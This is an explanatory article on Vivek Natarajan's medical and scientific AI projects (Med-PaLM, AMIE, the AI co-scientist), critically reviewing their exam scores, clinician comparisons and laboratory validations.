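# Vivek Natarajan on AI doctors and AI scientists: his talks and interviews

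## Who is Vivek Natarajan, and what did Med-PaLM teach him about testing medical AI?

Vivek Natarajan is a research lead at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he works on AI for medicine and science. He is known for three projects. He was the lead researcher on Med-PaLM, a line of medical question-answering models that began with *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (December 2022) and continued with Med-PaLM 2 the following spring. He co-leads AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) with the surgeon Alan Karthikesalingam. AMIE is a research system that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses and treatment, and Nature published two papers on it in 2025. He also co-led the AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating AI programs that proposes and ranks scientific hypotheses. Google DeepMind (2026) began opening it to individual researchers in May 2026.

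Natarajan grew up and studied electronics engineering in India, then took a master's degree in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin in 2015. His first job was at Meta, where he worked on speech recognition and conversational AI. He was interested in medicine before then. In 2013, he told Analytics India Magazine (2023), he built an app called "Ask the Doctor, Anytime Anywhere" using hand-written rules and older AI techniques, but it did not work well. His father's Parkinson's disease brought him back to the problem. In 2019 he joined Google, where Greg Corrado, a founder of the Google Brain research group, was putting together a medical AI team. When Natarajan warned him that he knew nothing about medicine, Corrado replied, "just come over, and we'll teach you," according to Business Insider's profile, *After seeing Parkinson's take his father, this Googler found a new mission*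 (2026).

Two years later, Natarajan and Karthikesalingam saw an early version of PaLM, Google's new language model, learn tasks from a few examples. They drafted a proposal for Google Brain's Moonshots programme, which funded risky long-term projects. More than 50 researchers eventually joined the project, and Med-PaLM was its first major result.

He has explained the work mostly in long conversations. Four were with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution: *Google’s Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM2 with Vivek Natarajan* (2023) in May, *Google’s Multimodal Med-PaLM with Vivek Natarajan and Tao Tu* (2023) in August, *The AI Doctor Can See You Now* in June 2024 and *New in Nature* (2025) in April. He and Karthikesalingam also appeared on the NEJM AI Grand Rounds podcast, in *Google’s Exploration of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2023), and he spoke for nearly two hours on The Gradient's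 *Vivek Natarajan* (2024). His more recent appearances are lectures. He gave a keynote at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in October 2025, *Accelerating science and medicine with AI physician-scientists* (2025), a Stanford lecture in May 2026, and a talk at RAAIS, a London AI conference, in June 2026. The RAAIS organisers wrote up that talk in Air Street Press' *Accelerating science and medicine with collaborative agents* (2026). The May 2023 interview, recorded the week the Med-PaLM 2 paper came out, covers Med-PaLM in the most depth.

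### Sending a language model to medical school

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which makes it able to answer questions and hold conversations. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights. PaLM had 540 billion of them. Natarajan argued on The Cognitive Revolution that predicting words well across the whole internet takes some grasp of medicine, physics and biology as well as grammar. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to fit it to a field or task. The Med-PaLM team started from Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had already fine-tuned to follow all kinds of instructions.

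The team trained only a short prefix placed in front of every question, which took much less computation than retraining all 540 billion of the model's parameters on medical material. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it, and the prefix consisted of extra lists that correspond to no actual words. For each example, the model tried to predict a clinician's written answer word by word, and the training procedure adjusted the prefix, but not the model, to make the clinician's words more likely. Natarajan says the prefix held about a million numbers, or one for every half-million in the model, and that a training run took a few hours. The prefix gave the model general guidance on how to answer, and written instructions after it specified the task for the particular question.

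The expert dataset was tiny. Natarajan recalled "low triple digits" of examples for the published results, but the survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) puts the number at 40.

The team assumed that PaLM had already absorbed medical knowledge from its training text, so they used the forty answers to draw that knowledge out rather than to teach the model medicine. Natarajan compared the model to a vast library in which the prefix shines a light on the medical shelves. The prefix also taught the model how to talk to patients. A good clinician seldom tells a patient "you 100% have this" and instead says what it might be and which tests would settle it, and Natarajan wanted the model to convey uncertainty in the same way. He added that the method depends on size, because smaller models have less knowledge to draw out and respond less well to this kind of tuning.

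His slogan for the programme was "sending foundation models to medical school", a foundation model being a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular uses. He reasoned that models such as PaLM or GPT-4 need specialised training before they are used with patients, just as a bright generalist needs years of it. The slogan fits the first Med-PaLM a little awkwardly because, by his own account, the underlying model already had the textbook knowledge and only needed training in how to communicate with people. That is closer to residency, the supervised hospital training that follows medical school, and he made that comparison himself when he described clinicians' demonstrations and feedback to Analytics India Magazine.

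For Med-PaLM 2, the team dropped the prefix and updated all the weights, because the newer base model, PaLM 2, was more efficient to train and they had somewhat more data. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* that they trained it on about 193,000 multiple-choice questions from American and Indian medical exams and just 64 examples of long written answers. They weighted those 64 examples heavily enough to make up a quarter of the training.

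### The exam scores

The score that made headlines came from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise in the US. A typical question describes a patient in about a paragraph and offers several possible answers. Natarajan put the pass mark at around 60% and an expert score at around 85%. The best language model scored 33.3% in December 2020. Flan-PaLM reached 67.6% in late 2022, and Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% a few months later.

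That last figure belongs to a variant that the team tuned only on MedQA questions. The version of Med-PaLM 2 that wrote answers for the public scored 85.4%, using a two-step procedure. The model first wrote 11 trial answers with its reasoning. It then wrote 33 refined answers, rereading the question and all 11 attempts each time, and submitted the most common one. With a plain prompt containing five worked examples, the same model scored 79.7%.

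GPT-4-base, an OpenAI model with no medical tuning, scored 86.1% on the same questions. This weakens the case for the medical school idea, at least for exams, and Natarajan more or less conceded the point. He told The Cognitive Revolution that general models with simple prompting do fine on benchmarks, and that the value of specialising shows up only when doctors examine the answers closely. He said fine-tuning had brought an almost ninefold improvement on medical reasoning. But the ratings Singhal and colleagues published compare Med-PaLM 2 with physicians and the first Med-PaLM, not with an untuned PaLM 2 or GPT-4, so they don't show how much of the gain came from medical training and how much from a better base model. GPT-4 later passed 90% on the same set, according to the review *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*.

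Natarajan said that MedQA contains representative questions, and that doing well on them is "not the same as saying, well, this AI system has passed the USMLE." But *Pre-Read* (2026), a page of preparatory notes for his Stanford lecture three years later, describes Med-PaLM as the "First AI to pass US Medical License Exam".

If exam questions had been in the training text, a high score might reflect mostly recall. Natarajan said the team had checked for this and found an overlap below 10% for most of their test sets, but in the published analysis it was below 10% for only two of the nine and above 20% for the other seven. His broader conclusion still holds. For MedQA, the most important set, the team found long matching passages for just 12 of 1,273 questions, and the model did significantly better on the overlapping questions in only one of the nine sets.

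### What doctors saw in the answers

In May 2023, Natarajan said the exam "was good from a PR perspective" but a poor guide to usefulness in the real world. He had his own team's model in mind as an example.

*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from Flan-PaLM, which then held the record on MedQA, with answers written by clinicians. Both answered the same 140 questions, of the sort ordinary people type into a search engine. A separate panel of nine clinicians rated all the answers without knowing where each came from, and five lay people in India judged how helpful they were.

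| Share of answers that… | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| left out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contained wrong or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| lay raters found helpful | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

So a model with a comfortable passing score gave potentially harmful answers almost a third of the time. This is partly because the experts who write exam questions do much of the doctor's work in advance, by picking out the relevant facts and choosing cases with a generally preferred answer. Someone who asks a search engine about a symptom hasn't picked out the relevant facts, and their question may not have a generally preferred answer.

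The middle column is the best evidence for the assumption behind Med-PaLM. The 140 test questions did not overlap with the training examples, so the prefix cannot have supplied the missing facts, yet agreement with consensus rose by 30 points. The model must already have had the knowledge. But the fourth row shows that tuning slightly increased the rate of wrong or inappropriate content, leaving it at over ten times the clinicians' rate. Singhal and colleagues suspected that Med-PaLM had learned to write fuller answers, which omit less but leave more room for mistakes. A prefix that teaches a model how to answer does not remove false information from the underlying model. Only one person rated each answer, so small differences in the table deserve little weight, but the gap between 18.7% for Med-PaLM and 1.4% for clinicians is large. The team concluded that Med-PaLM "remains inferior to clinicians".

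By the following May, Med-PaLM 2's results made that verdict look out of date. The team showed physicians pairs of answers to 1,066 consumer questions, one by the model and one by a physician, and asked which was better on nine measures. The raters preferred the model's answers on eight, including reasoning, omissions and likelihood of harm. They judged that the model's answer better reflected medical consensus 72.9% of the time. The exception was again inaccurate or irrelevant content, on which the physicians' answers did better.

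Labenz asked whether "inferior to clinicians" still held. Natarajan said only that the model had done better on this kind of question, in this dataset and this setup, and then raised a problem with the comparison. Doctors get into the habit of writing briefly because they are short of time, and he suspected that they had done so in the study too, even though they had no time limit and could look things up. The answer lengths support his suspicion. On the smaller set of 140 questions, the median length was 337.5 characters for physicians' answers and 794 for Med-PaLM 2's.

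This matters a lot for interpreting the result, because a longer answer tends to leave out less, show more knowledge and contain more that doesn't belong, which is roughly the pattern the raters reported. It is harder to see why length would make an answer look safer, unless raters counted a missing warning as a harm. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that length may have helped the model. They also reported that Med-PaLM 2's answers to the 140 questions scored about the same as the doctors' when physicians rated them one at a time.

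Natarajan wanted to repeat the comparison with physicians who were "the best possible version" of themselves and knew how people would use their answers. A later pilot with real medical questions made the test somewhat tougher by including specialists. According to the abstract on Google Research's *Vivek Natarajan* page, the specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of general physicians 65% of the time, but specialists' answers were still preferred overall.

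None of these tests let the model ask questions. Whether a headache is worrying depends on the patient's history, so the right reply is often to ask about it. Med-PaLM 2 would instead list every possible cause. Natarajan and Karthikesalingam built their next system, AMIE, to take patients' histories.

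## Why does he want an AI doctor, and what has AMIE shown?

Natarajan wants an AI doctor because most people can't get to a good human one. He told his RAAIS audience in 2026 that world-class medicine is "pretty much a geographic and socioeconomic lottery", according to Air Street Press. Introducing him on The Cognitive Revolution in May 2023, Labenz said that Natarajan grew up in rural India, where care often came at great cost, if at all. His failed 2013 app was a first attempt to solve this problem. In the 2023 interview, Natarajan said that billions of people have medical questions and that their current standard of care "is nothing", so AI could help them a great deal once researchers had validated it.

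An expensive AI doctor wouldn't help these people much. On The Cognitive Revolution in June 2024, Labenz said he would happily pay $500 a month for an AI product that worked. Natarajan replied that even $500 a year is out of the question in large parts of India and Africa. A price that shut out 99% of people would widen the gaps in care that he wants to close. He is counting on the falling cost of computation and on smaller models, some small enough to run on a phone. His colleague Khaled Saab added that text chat costs much less to run than audio or video.

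By April 2025 Natarajan was applying the argument to rich countries too. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he believed Americans were waiting 12 to 18 months to see a neurologist, and he partly blamed the division of medicine into specialties. He argued that specialties such as cardiology and neurology exist mainly because one human brain can hold only so much expertise. An AI doesn't have that limit, so a patient might carry one that serves as both a primary care doctor and an expert neurologist.

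This is plausible for the parts of medicine that consist of knowing and reasoning. But doctors also specialise to practise procedures with their hands, which a chat system can't do. The year before, Natarajan's team had stepped back from building one medical model that did everything, because such a model was too large and costly for some uses. To keep costs down, an AI doctor for billions of people may also end up divided into specialists.

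### Learning to lead a consultation

A chatbot's user normally leads the conversation, but in a clinic the doctor has to lead, because the patient doesn't know which facts matter. The doctor chooses each question based on the answers so far, decides when there is enough information, and tries to keep the patient at ease. After Med-PaLM, Natarajan and his colleagues guessed that a model would need at least two more years to learn to do this, but he says it took about six months.

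The team first tried training on real consultations. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, describe a set of nearly 99,000 transcripts from American clinic visits. These were full of interruptions, slang and references to things that nobody had named aloud, and they covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. So the team turned to self-play, in which copies of a system interact with one another and learn from the results. AMIE, which at that point ran on PaLM 2, played every part:

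1. AMIE invents a patient. Given a condition, it retrieves 60 passages from the web about who gets it, what the symptoms are and how doctors manage it. After a filter removes the irrelevant ones, it writes a case with a medical history and a known diagnosis.
2. One copy of AMIE plays this patient and another plays the doctor. They exchange messages until a third copy, the moderator, judges that the conversation has run its course.
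3. A fourth copy, the critic, knows the true diagnosis and gives the doctor feedback. The doctor then starts again with the same patient, with the earlier attempt to refer to. This happens twice.
4. The team throws out conversations in which the doctor failed to reach an accurate diagnosis.
5. The team fine-tunes AMIE on the remaining conversations, along with the real transcripts, exam questions and summaries of medical notes. AMIE learns both the doctor's lines and the patient's, and the improved version goes back to the first step.

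AMIE also prepares each reply in stages. It first summarises the information it has, lists possible diagnoses and notes what is missing. Then it drafts a message, and finally it revises the draft for accuracy and tone.

Natarajan often compares this to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go partly by playing against itself. The comparison is a bit generous, because a game of Go has a winner and a consultation doesn't. The known diagnosis gives AMIE something like a final score, but for empathy or professionalism it depends on the critic, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the critic was limited by how well they could write down what makes a good conversation. In South Park Commons' panel discussion *Future of Medical AI & Search*, Natarajan said that the team tracks 60 measures of a consultation for this reason.

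Karthikesalingam once advised Natarajan to "always go with the one who has more gray hair" when choosing between doctors, and the team uses self-play to give AMIE that experience. Natarajan's talks don't make clear how much of it AMIE has. Air Street Press reports both "millions" and "hundreds of millions" of simulated dialogues, but the Nature article and its preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), give a much lower figure of 11,686 for each round of fine-tuning. Natarajan told The Cognitive Revolution that there were seven rounds, which makes about 82,000 finished dialogues, or about 245,000 counting the doctor's earlier attempts.

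So the system the team tested against doctors was trained on far fewer than a million conversations. The larger number seems to refer to later work. In June 2024 Natarajan said that the project hadn't stopped with the paper and that one could imagine the total reaching hundreds of millions, and on the panel he said that simulations "can hit" that number. Even 82,000 is more than the 10,000 to 50,000 patients he thinks a doctor sees in a career. But the simulated consultations averaged 21 turns, compared with 150 in the real transcripts, and the same model generated all the patients. Natarajan has said that more simulated data helps only if it contains something new to the model.

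### AMIE against primary care doctors

Tu and colleagues tested AMIE with simulated consultations, a format medical schools use to examine students. A trained actor plays a patient from a script, and the doctor has to find out what is wrong. The team collected 159 scenarios from India, Canada and the UK, and recruited 20 primary care doctors and 20 actors. Actors played each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order. The actors didn't know which was which, and AMIE and the doctors had instructions not to tell them. Each consultation lasted at most 20 minutes, after which AMIE or the doctor submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a plan. Three specialists in the relevant field then graded AMIE's and the doctor's work without knowing whose was whose.

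AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, whether the specialists counted only the first entry on each list or all ten. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. One of the two exceptions was hallucination, where they found no significant difference. The actors rated AMIE higher on 25 of 26 measures, including measures of empathy.

In a follow-up test, the team gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asked it for diagnoses. An automated grader found these about as accurate as the ones AMIE reached from its own consultations, and more accurate than the doctors' own. Natarajan was right that a language model could learn to lead a consultation, since AMIE asked questions about as well as the doctors did. But its advantage over them came from turning the answers into a diagnosis, a skill much closer to what exam questions already tested.

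The follow-up also partly answers the most common objection, that doctors don't normally work by text chat. The doctors had only two practice sessions with the format, and it removed their tone of voice and facial expressions. That is a serious problem for the empathy scores, especially since AMIE, like Med-PaLM 2, wrote longer and more structured replies. It explains less of the diagnostic gap, since AMIE still did better than the doctors when it worked from their transcripts. Natarajan conceded in June 2024 that the comparison was "not totally fair", and said some of the doctors may have come to the study after a long day in clinic. He was less careful at RAAIS two years later, saying "I'm kind of sorry about the doctors and humans in your life" after he presented the empathy results.

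Only 13 of the study's 159 scenarios involved a patient with no new disease to find, whereas much of primary care consists of ruling disease out. A system that tended to find illness would have looked good in this test. AMIE also did worse in simulations when the patient had low English literacy, which is a problem for a project that aims to reach people whom medicine now neglects.

Diagnosis is also only the beginning of care. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, tested a new version of AMIE on 100 scenarios of three visits each, against 21 primary care doctors. This version ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two parts. One part talked to the patient. The other searched 627 clinical guideline documents, read the most relevant ones in full, drafted four treatment plans and merged them into one with citations.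 The doctors could consult the same guidelines. Specialists again graded the results blind:

| Share rated favourably (AMIE / doctors) | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Recommended treatments appropriate | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |
| Chose applicable guidelines | 91% / 87% | 92% / 94% | 91% / 92% |

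The doctors didn't significantly outscore AMIE on any of the 15 measures. AMIE's widest lead was in precision, which means naming the drug, dose and duration rather than just saying to prescribe an antibiotic. Some of this lead may reflect how much people bother to type, and the ordering software in a real clinic prompts doctors for such details. The guidelines were also British, while the doctors practised in Canada and India. But the visits were only a day or two apart, which probably made it easier for the doctors to remember their patients.

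Liévin and colleagues also found that AMIE's special design may not matter for long. In automated tests, the extra reasoning steps around the conversation clearly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash but did little or nothing for the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. There was the same doubt about Med-PaLM when a general model matched its exam scores. The result makes the engineering by Natarajan's team look less important, but it also makes his hope of a cheap AI doctor look more realistic.

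### Helping cardiologists

Those two studies compared AMIE with doctors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AMIE could help them, using the records of 107 real patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient from test results, one with AMIE's help and one without. Specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE's help.

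They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest a tie. Clinically significant errors appeared in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones, and important omissions in 17.8% and 37.4%. The cardiologists said AMIE saved them time in about half the cases. They also said it had probably produced a clinically significant hallucination in 6.5% of cases, though it tended to correct itself when they challenged it.

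Anil Palepu, who worked on the study, told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that the results of an earlier version were "like a landslide". The published paper calls the improvement "clear, albeit modest", which fits the numbers better. The specialists saw no significant difference in diagnosis or referral decisions. The gains came from fuller management plans and better choices of further tests. Nobody followed the patients to see whether they would have fared better.

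The trial isn't evidence for self-play either. This AMIE was a general model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with web search and a routine for criticising its own answers, and the team adjusted it using just nine cases. The name AMIE has covered three rather different systems, so a strength found in one may not carry over to the others.

### What happens with real users

Palepu said real patients won't necessarily stick to a script the way actors do. The actors in the diagnostic study were also medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, who know which symptoms matter and how to describe them, even when playing patients who don't.

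In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led team (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 British adults everyday medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had help from one of three chatbots, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

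Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than people without a chatbot. They were also no better than that group at choosing what to do. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or more, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

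Bean and colleagues then replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. Their results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. AMIE learned from similar simulated patients.

The study doesn't show that AMIE would fail in the same way. The chatbots were general models from 2024 that mostly let the user lead, while the AMIE team trained it to ask for missing details, which might fix the first problem. The second is harder to rule out, because the AMIE studies graded the diagnoses that AMIE submitted in a questionnaire, while Bean and colleagues graded what the person believed at the end. A patient could leave an excellent consultation with the wrong idea without lowering AMIE's diagnostic score.

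Natarajan had answered this kind of objection in June 2024. He compared simulation to the laboratory work that comes before a drug trial, where a good result justifies testing on people, first for safety and then for benefit. He said there was not yet enough data to show that these systems improve on ordinary care. This is a good answer, but it means that AMIE's wins over doctors justify running trials and can't replace their results. His team has since begun supervised work with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

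### From co-doctor to triad

In May 2023 Natarajan expected that, wherever doctors weren't scarce, AI would be a "co-doctor" for the foreseeable future. It would listen in on consultations, interpret information such as genetic data that most doctors can't yet read, and leave the decisions to the doctor. At RAAIS in 2026 he still said that "the story is still about augmentation", but he described a larger role for the AI. He thinks the long-standing pair of doctor and patient is becoming a triad, with the AI as a teammate rather than a tool.

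The cardiology trial supports this picture, but other evidence is less favorable. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a 2024 trial in JAMA Network Open in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, while GPT-4 on its own outscored both groups of doctors by 16 percentage points. Doctors can evidently fail to use good advice from a model, much as the British volunteers did, so adding an AI to the consultation doesn't guarantee better care.

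The triad is also in tension with the access argument, because it needs a doctor and the people Natarajan most wants to help often don't have one. On the South Park Commons panel, he said that the same technology could serve as an assistant or run fully automated. For now, his team is building the version with a doctor present. Its next project is the AI co-clinician, which he introduced at RAAIS as an expression of the triad idea.

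## What does he claim for AI scientists, and does the evidence hold?

Natarajan claims that AI can reliably discover things nobody knew. The idea goes back to 2023, when Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, contacted Natarajan and his colleague Tao Tu and told them that Med-PaLM could help millions of people with rare diseases. Peltz thought that a model trained on so much scientific text might work out the genetic causes of these diseases. Most of the team thought it was too early to try, according to Air Street Press.

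They started with a kind of hearing loss in mice that Peltz had a grant to study. Natarajan told The Cognitive Revolution in April 2025 that Med-PaLM suggested a genetic cause Peltz hadn't thought of, and that Peltz's lab then reversed the hearing loss with gene editing. But the model had also made thousands of suggestions that were "utter garbage", and Natarajan said a less experienced scientist might have given up after reading the first five.

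So Med-PaLM could produce a good idea, but an expert had to find it. Natarajan wanted a system whose every suggestion was worth reading, and about 18 months of work on that problem produced the AI co-scientist.

Over the same period he changed his mind about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. He used to see hallucination and creativity as two aspects of the same thing. He found older models more useful before post-training, the later training that makes a model helpful and well behaved, because they were more likely to produce crazy ideas. By April 2025 he thought this no longer held, since the team could now get new ideas from a structured process. He admitted that they might be losing some ideas that only a wilder model would produce.

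A year later he was stricter. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of the lab's researchers, he warned that one hallucinated claim deep in a long output "can invalidate the whole thing". These views are more compatible than they seem. A wild guess does little harm as a hypothesis, because a scientist will test it anyway, but it does a lot of harm among the facts that are supposed to support the hypothesis.

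### How the co-scientist works

Natarajan argues that chatbots mostly give quick answers from surface patterns, while a scientist may think about a problem for weeks. The co-scientist is a way to make a model work through a problem at length. It uses several agents, all copies of Google's general model Gemini with different instructions. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes each agent's role.

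The scientist types in a goal, such as explaining what drives liver scarring, and a supervisor agent divides up the work. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. A proximity agent groups similar ones so that the system doesn't keep exploring the same idea. A reflection agent checks each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, as a peer reviewer would. A ranking agent takes the hypotheses two at a time, stages a written debate between them and picks a winner, using criteria it derives from the scientist's goal. An evolution agent refines and combines the best ones for the next round. A meta-review agent summarizes the lessons from the debates, passes them to the other agents and writes the final proposal. The scientist can add ideas along the way.

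Each debate changes the Elo ratings of the two hypotheses. Chess players use the same kind of score, and it moves further when the result is a surprise. Suppose hypothesis A has a rating of 1,200 and hypothesis B has 1,300. The Elo formula gives A's expected score:

1 / (1 + 10^((1300 − 1200) / 400)) ≈ 0.36

A should win about 36% of the time. If A wins, its rating goes up by K × (1 − 0.36), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K at 32, a common choice in chess, A gains about 20.5 points and B loses the same number, leaving them at 1,220.5 and 1,279.5. If B had won, as expected, B would have gained only about 11.5 points and A would have lost the same number.

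A high rating means that Gemini judged a hypothesis better than its rivals. The hypothesis can still be false, and it may have beaten only bad ideas. In the team's automated evaluations, hypotheses improved as the system used more computation, but only laboratory experiments can show whether they are right.

Natarajan took the idea of a tournament from AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft. Unlike AMIE's self-play, the tournament involves no retraining. The lessons from each round are added as text to the prompt for the next round. This works because Gemini can take in up to two million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Natarajan conceded that the team hadn't specifically measured how well the model used so much text. They had it generate many ideas per round and hoped that at least one would reflect the important feedback.

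The system also needs new information from outside. When the team just called a model repeatedly, its ideas became too similar. Web search adds new information in each round, and specialised scientific databases can do the same. Natarajan acknowledged that no amount of computation will supply a missing fact if the system has no way to get it. He thinks many of the problems people care about are neither that hopeless nor so easy that a first attempt would solve them.

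He also called the tournament "somewhat inefficient". Comparing every pair of 1,000 hypotheses would take 499,500 debates, so the team avoids most of them by grouping the hypotheses. He said the need to compare ideas in pairs suggests that the models may not be able to judge an idea on its own. He expects future models to do more of the comparing internally, although he noted that writing it out makes the reasoning easier to inspect. Even with this inefficiency, he estimated that most questions would cost less than $10 to run.

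Natarajan's team took the co-scientist's ideas straight to experts and tried to persuade them to run the experiments, because perfecting every component first would have taken another year. Other groups build benchmarks for their AI scientists and try to raise the score. A real experiment is worth more than a benchmark score, but the case for the co-scientist rests on a few projects with chosen collaborators, which don't show how often its ideas are good. Med-PaLM had the same problem, which the team set out to fix.

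### Old drugs for leukaemia and liver disease

Two of the three main tests involved drug repurposing, or finding new medical uses for existing drugs. Physician-scientists at Houston Methodist hospital in Texas used the co-scientist to look for drugs and drug combinations against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Some of its candidates inhibited tumour cells at concentrations that doctors could realistically use. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues reported the work in their paper on the system, published in Nature in May 2026. According to Nature Asia, the tests used cell lines, and clinical validation is still to come. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since many compounds stop cancer cells in a dish and then fail in patients.

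The liver test is more informative because it compared the co-scientist's choices with a human's. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied the scarring that builds up in a damaged liver and has few treatments. Peltz led the work, and Natarajan is a co-author. The team asked the co-scientist for testable hypotheses about epigenomic changes, which alter how active genes are without altering the DNA sequence. It recommended drugs against three types of protein that control these changes. Peltz chose two other targets from his own review of the literature.

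The team grew organoids, tiny clusters of human liver tissue, from stem cells. They then added TGFβ, a signalling protein that triggers scarring, and one of 25 drugs. A fluorescent label marked the cells that produce collagen, the main material of scars, so a brighter organoid meant more scarring. For the drugs that worked, the team also measured how much each one prevented TGFβ from changing the structure of chromatin, the packaging of DNA that affects which genes a cell can use.

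| Target of the drug | Who chose it | Reduced scarring? | Chromatin changes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC (vorinostat) | Co-scientist | Yes | 91% |
| BRD4 | Co-scientist | Yes | 43% |
| DNMT1 | Co-scientist | No, and toxic | – |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No | – |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No | – |
| TGFβ receptor | Known from earlier work | Yes | 100% |
| p38 | Known from earlier work | Yes | 94.3% |
| GSK3β | Known from earlier work | Yes | 84% |

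Google DeepMind often cites the fact that two of the co-scientist's three targets worked while neither of Peltz's two did, but the sample is tiny. If exactly two of the five targets were going to work and the targets had been assigned at random, both would have been among the co-scientist's three 30% of the time. Peltz's choices were also reasonable. Drugs against EZH2, one of his targets, had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models. The organoids contain no immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease, so a drug that fails in them might still have an effect in a whole animal.

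The 91% figure that Natarajan presented at RAAIS for vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, refers to the number of genes affected, not the amount of scarring. TGFβ changed the chromatin around 636 genes, and vorinostat reduced that number by 91%. Two of the drugs from earlier work did better on this measure, and the BRD4 drug blocked scarring while preventing less than half of the chromatin changes. Vorinostat is attractive mainly because doctors already prescribe it and know its side effects. It also increased the number of working liver cells in the organoids.

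Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already known to act against fibrosis and that there was "nothing new here" (*Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, 2025). Guan and colleagues later wrote that nobody had previously considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but in the next sentence they cite earlier work in which the drug made scar-forming liver cells less active in a dish and reduced fibrosis in rodents. Google DeepMind replies, in effect, that one of the drugs had appeared in only "a handful of papers" on the disease, and that the AI is meant to find such papers.

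O'Reilly is right about the novelty. Researchers had already made the vorinostat connection, at least in animals, although Air Street Press calls it the kind a liver specialist might never make. Google's reply is still reasonable, because a neglected lead can be as useful to patients as a new one. Peltz had read the literature himself and picked two other targets. The co-scientist's contribution here was closer to an excellent literature search than to a discovery, and the human organoid data came from Peltz's lab.

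### The unpublished answer

The most famous test came from José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London. Natarajan said it took months to get enough of their time, and he didn't think they believed AI could do this. According to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, they realised that a new answer might take years to check. So they gave the system a question they had already answered in the laboratory but hadn't published. This let them check its answer at once, and the model couldn't have read the answer anywhere.

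Some pieces of DNA move between bacteria and help spread antibiotic resistance. Penadés wanted to know how one family of them got into so many different species. His team had found that this DNA picks up tails from viruses that infect bacteria. A virus uses its tail to attach to a bacterium, so a new tail can let the DNA enter a new species.

Google's team received the question around Thanksgiving 2024 and ran the system for about two days. It returned five hypotheses, and the first was the unpublished answer. Natarajan says Penadés emailed within ten minutes of getting the results, wanting to talk immediately and asking whether Google was reading his email. Penadés thought the other four hypotheses also made sense, and his lab is now working on one it had never considered.

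Labenz asked whether there was any reason not to call this a genuine discovery by an AI. New Scientist had reported a fairly good reason two months earlier. In 2023 Penadés's team had published a paper showing that these elements steal tails from viruses, and the co-scientist had that paper. At the time, the researchers thought the elements could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later learned that the elements can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. This was the missing step, and the system may have found it because it overlooked the supposed restriction that had held the researchers back.

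Penadés agrees that the system put together published work. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist. He added that other AI systems had failed on the same question. Natarajan also said that the prompt contained some clues, though it didn't reveal the answer.

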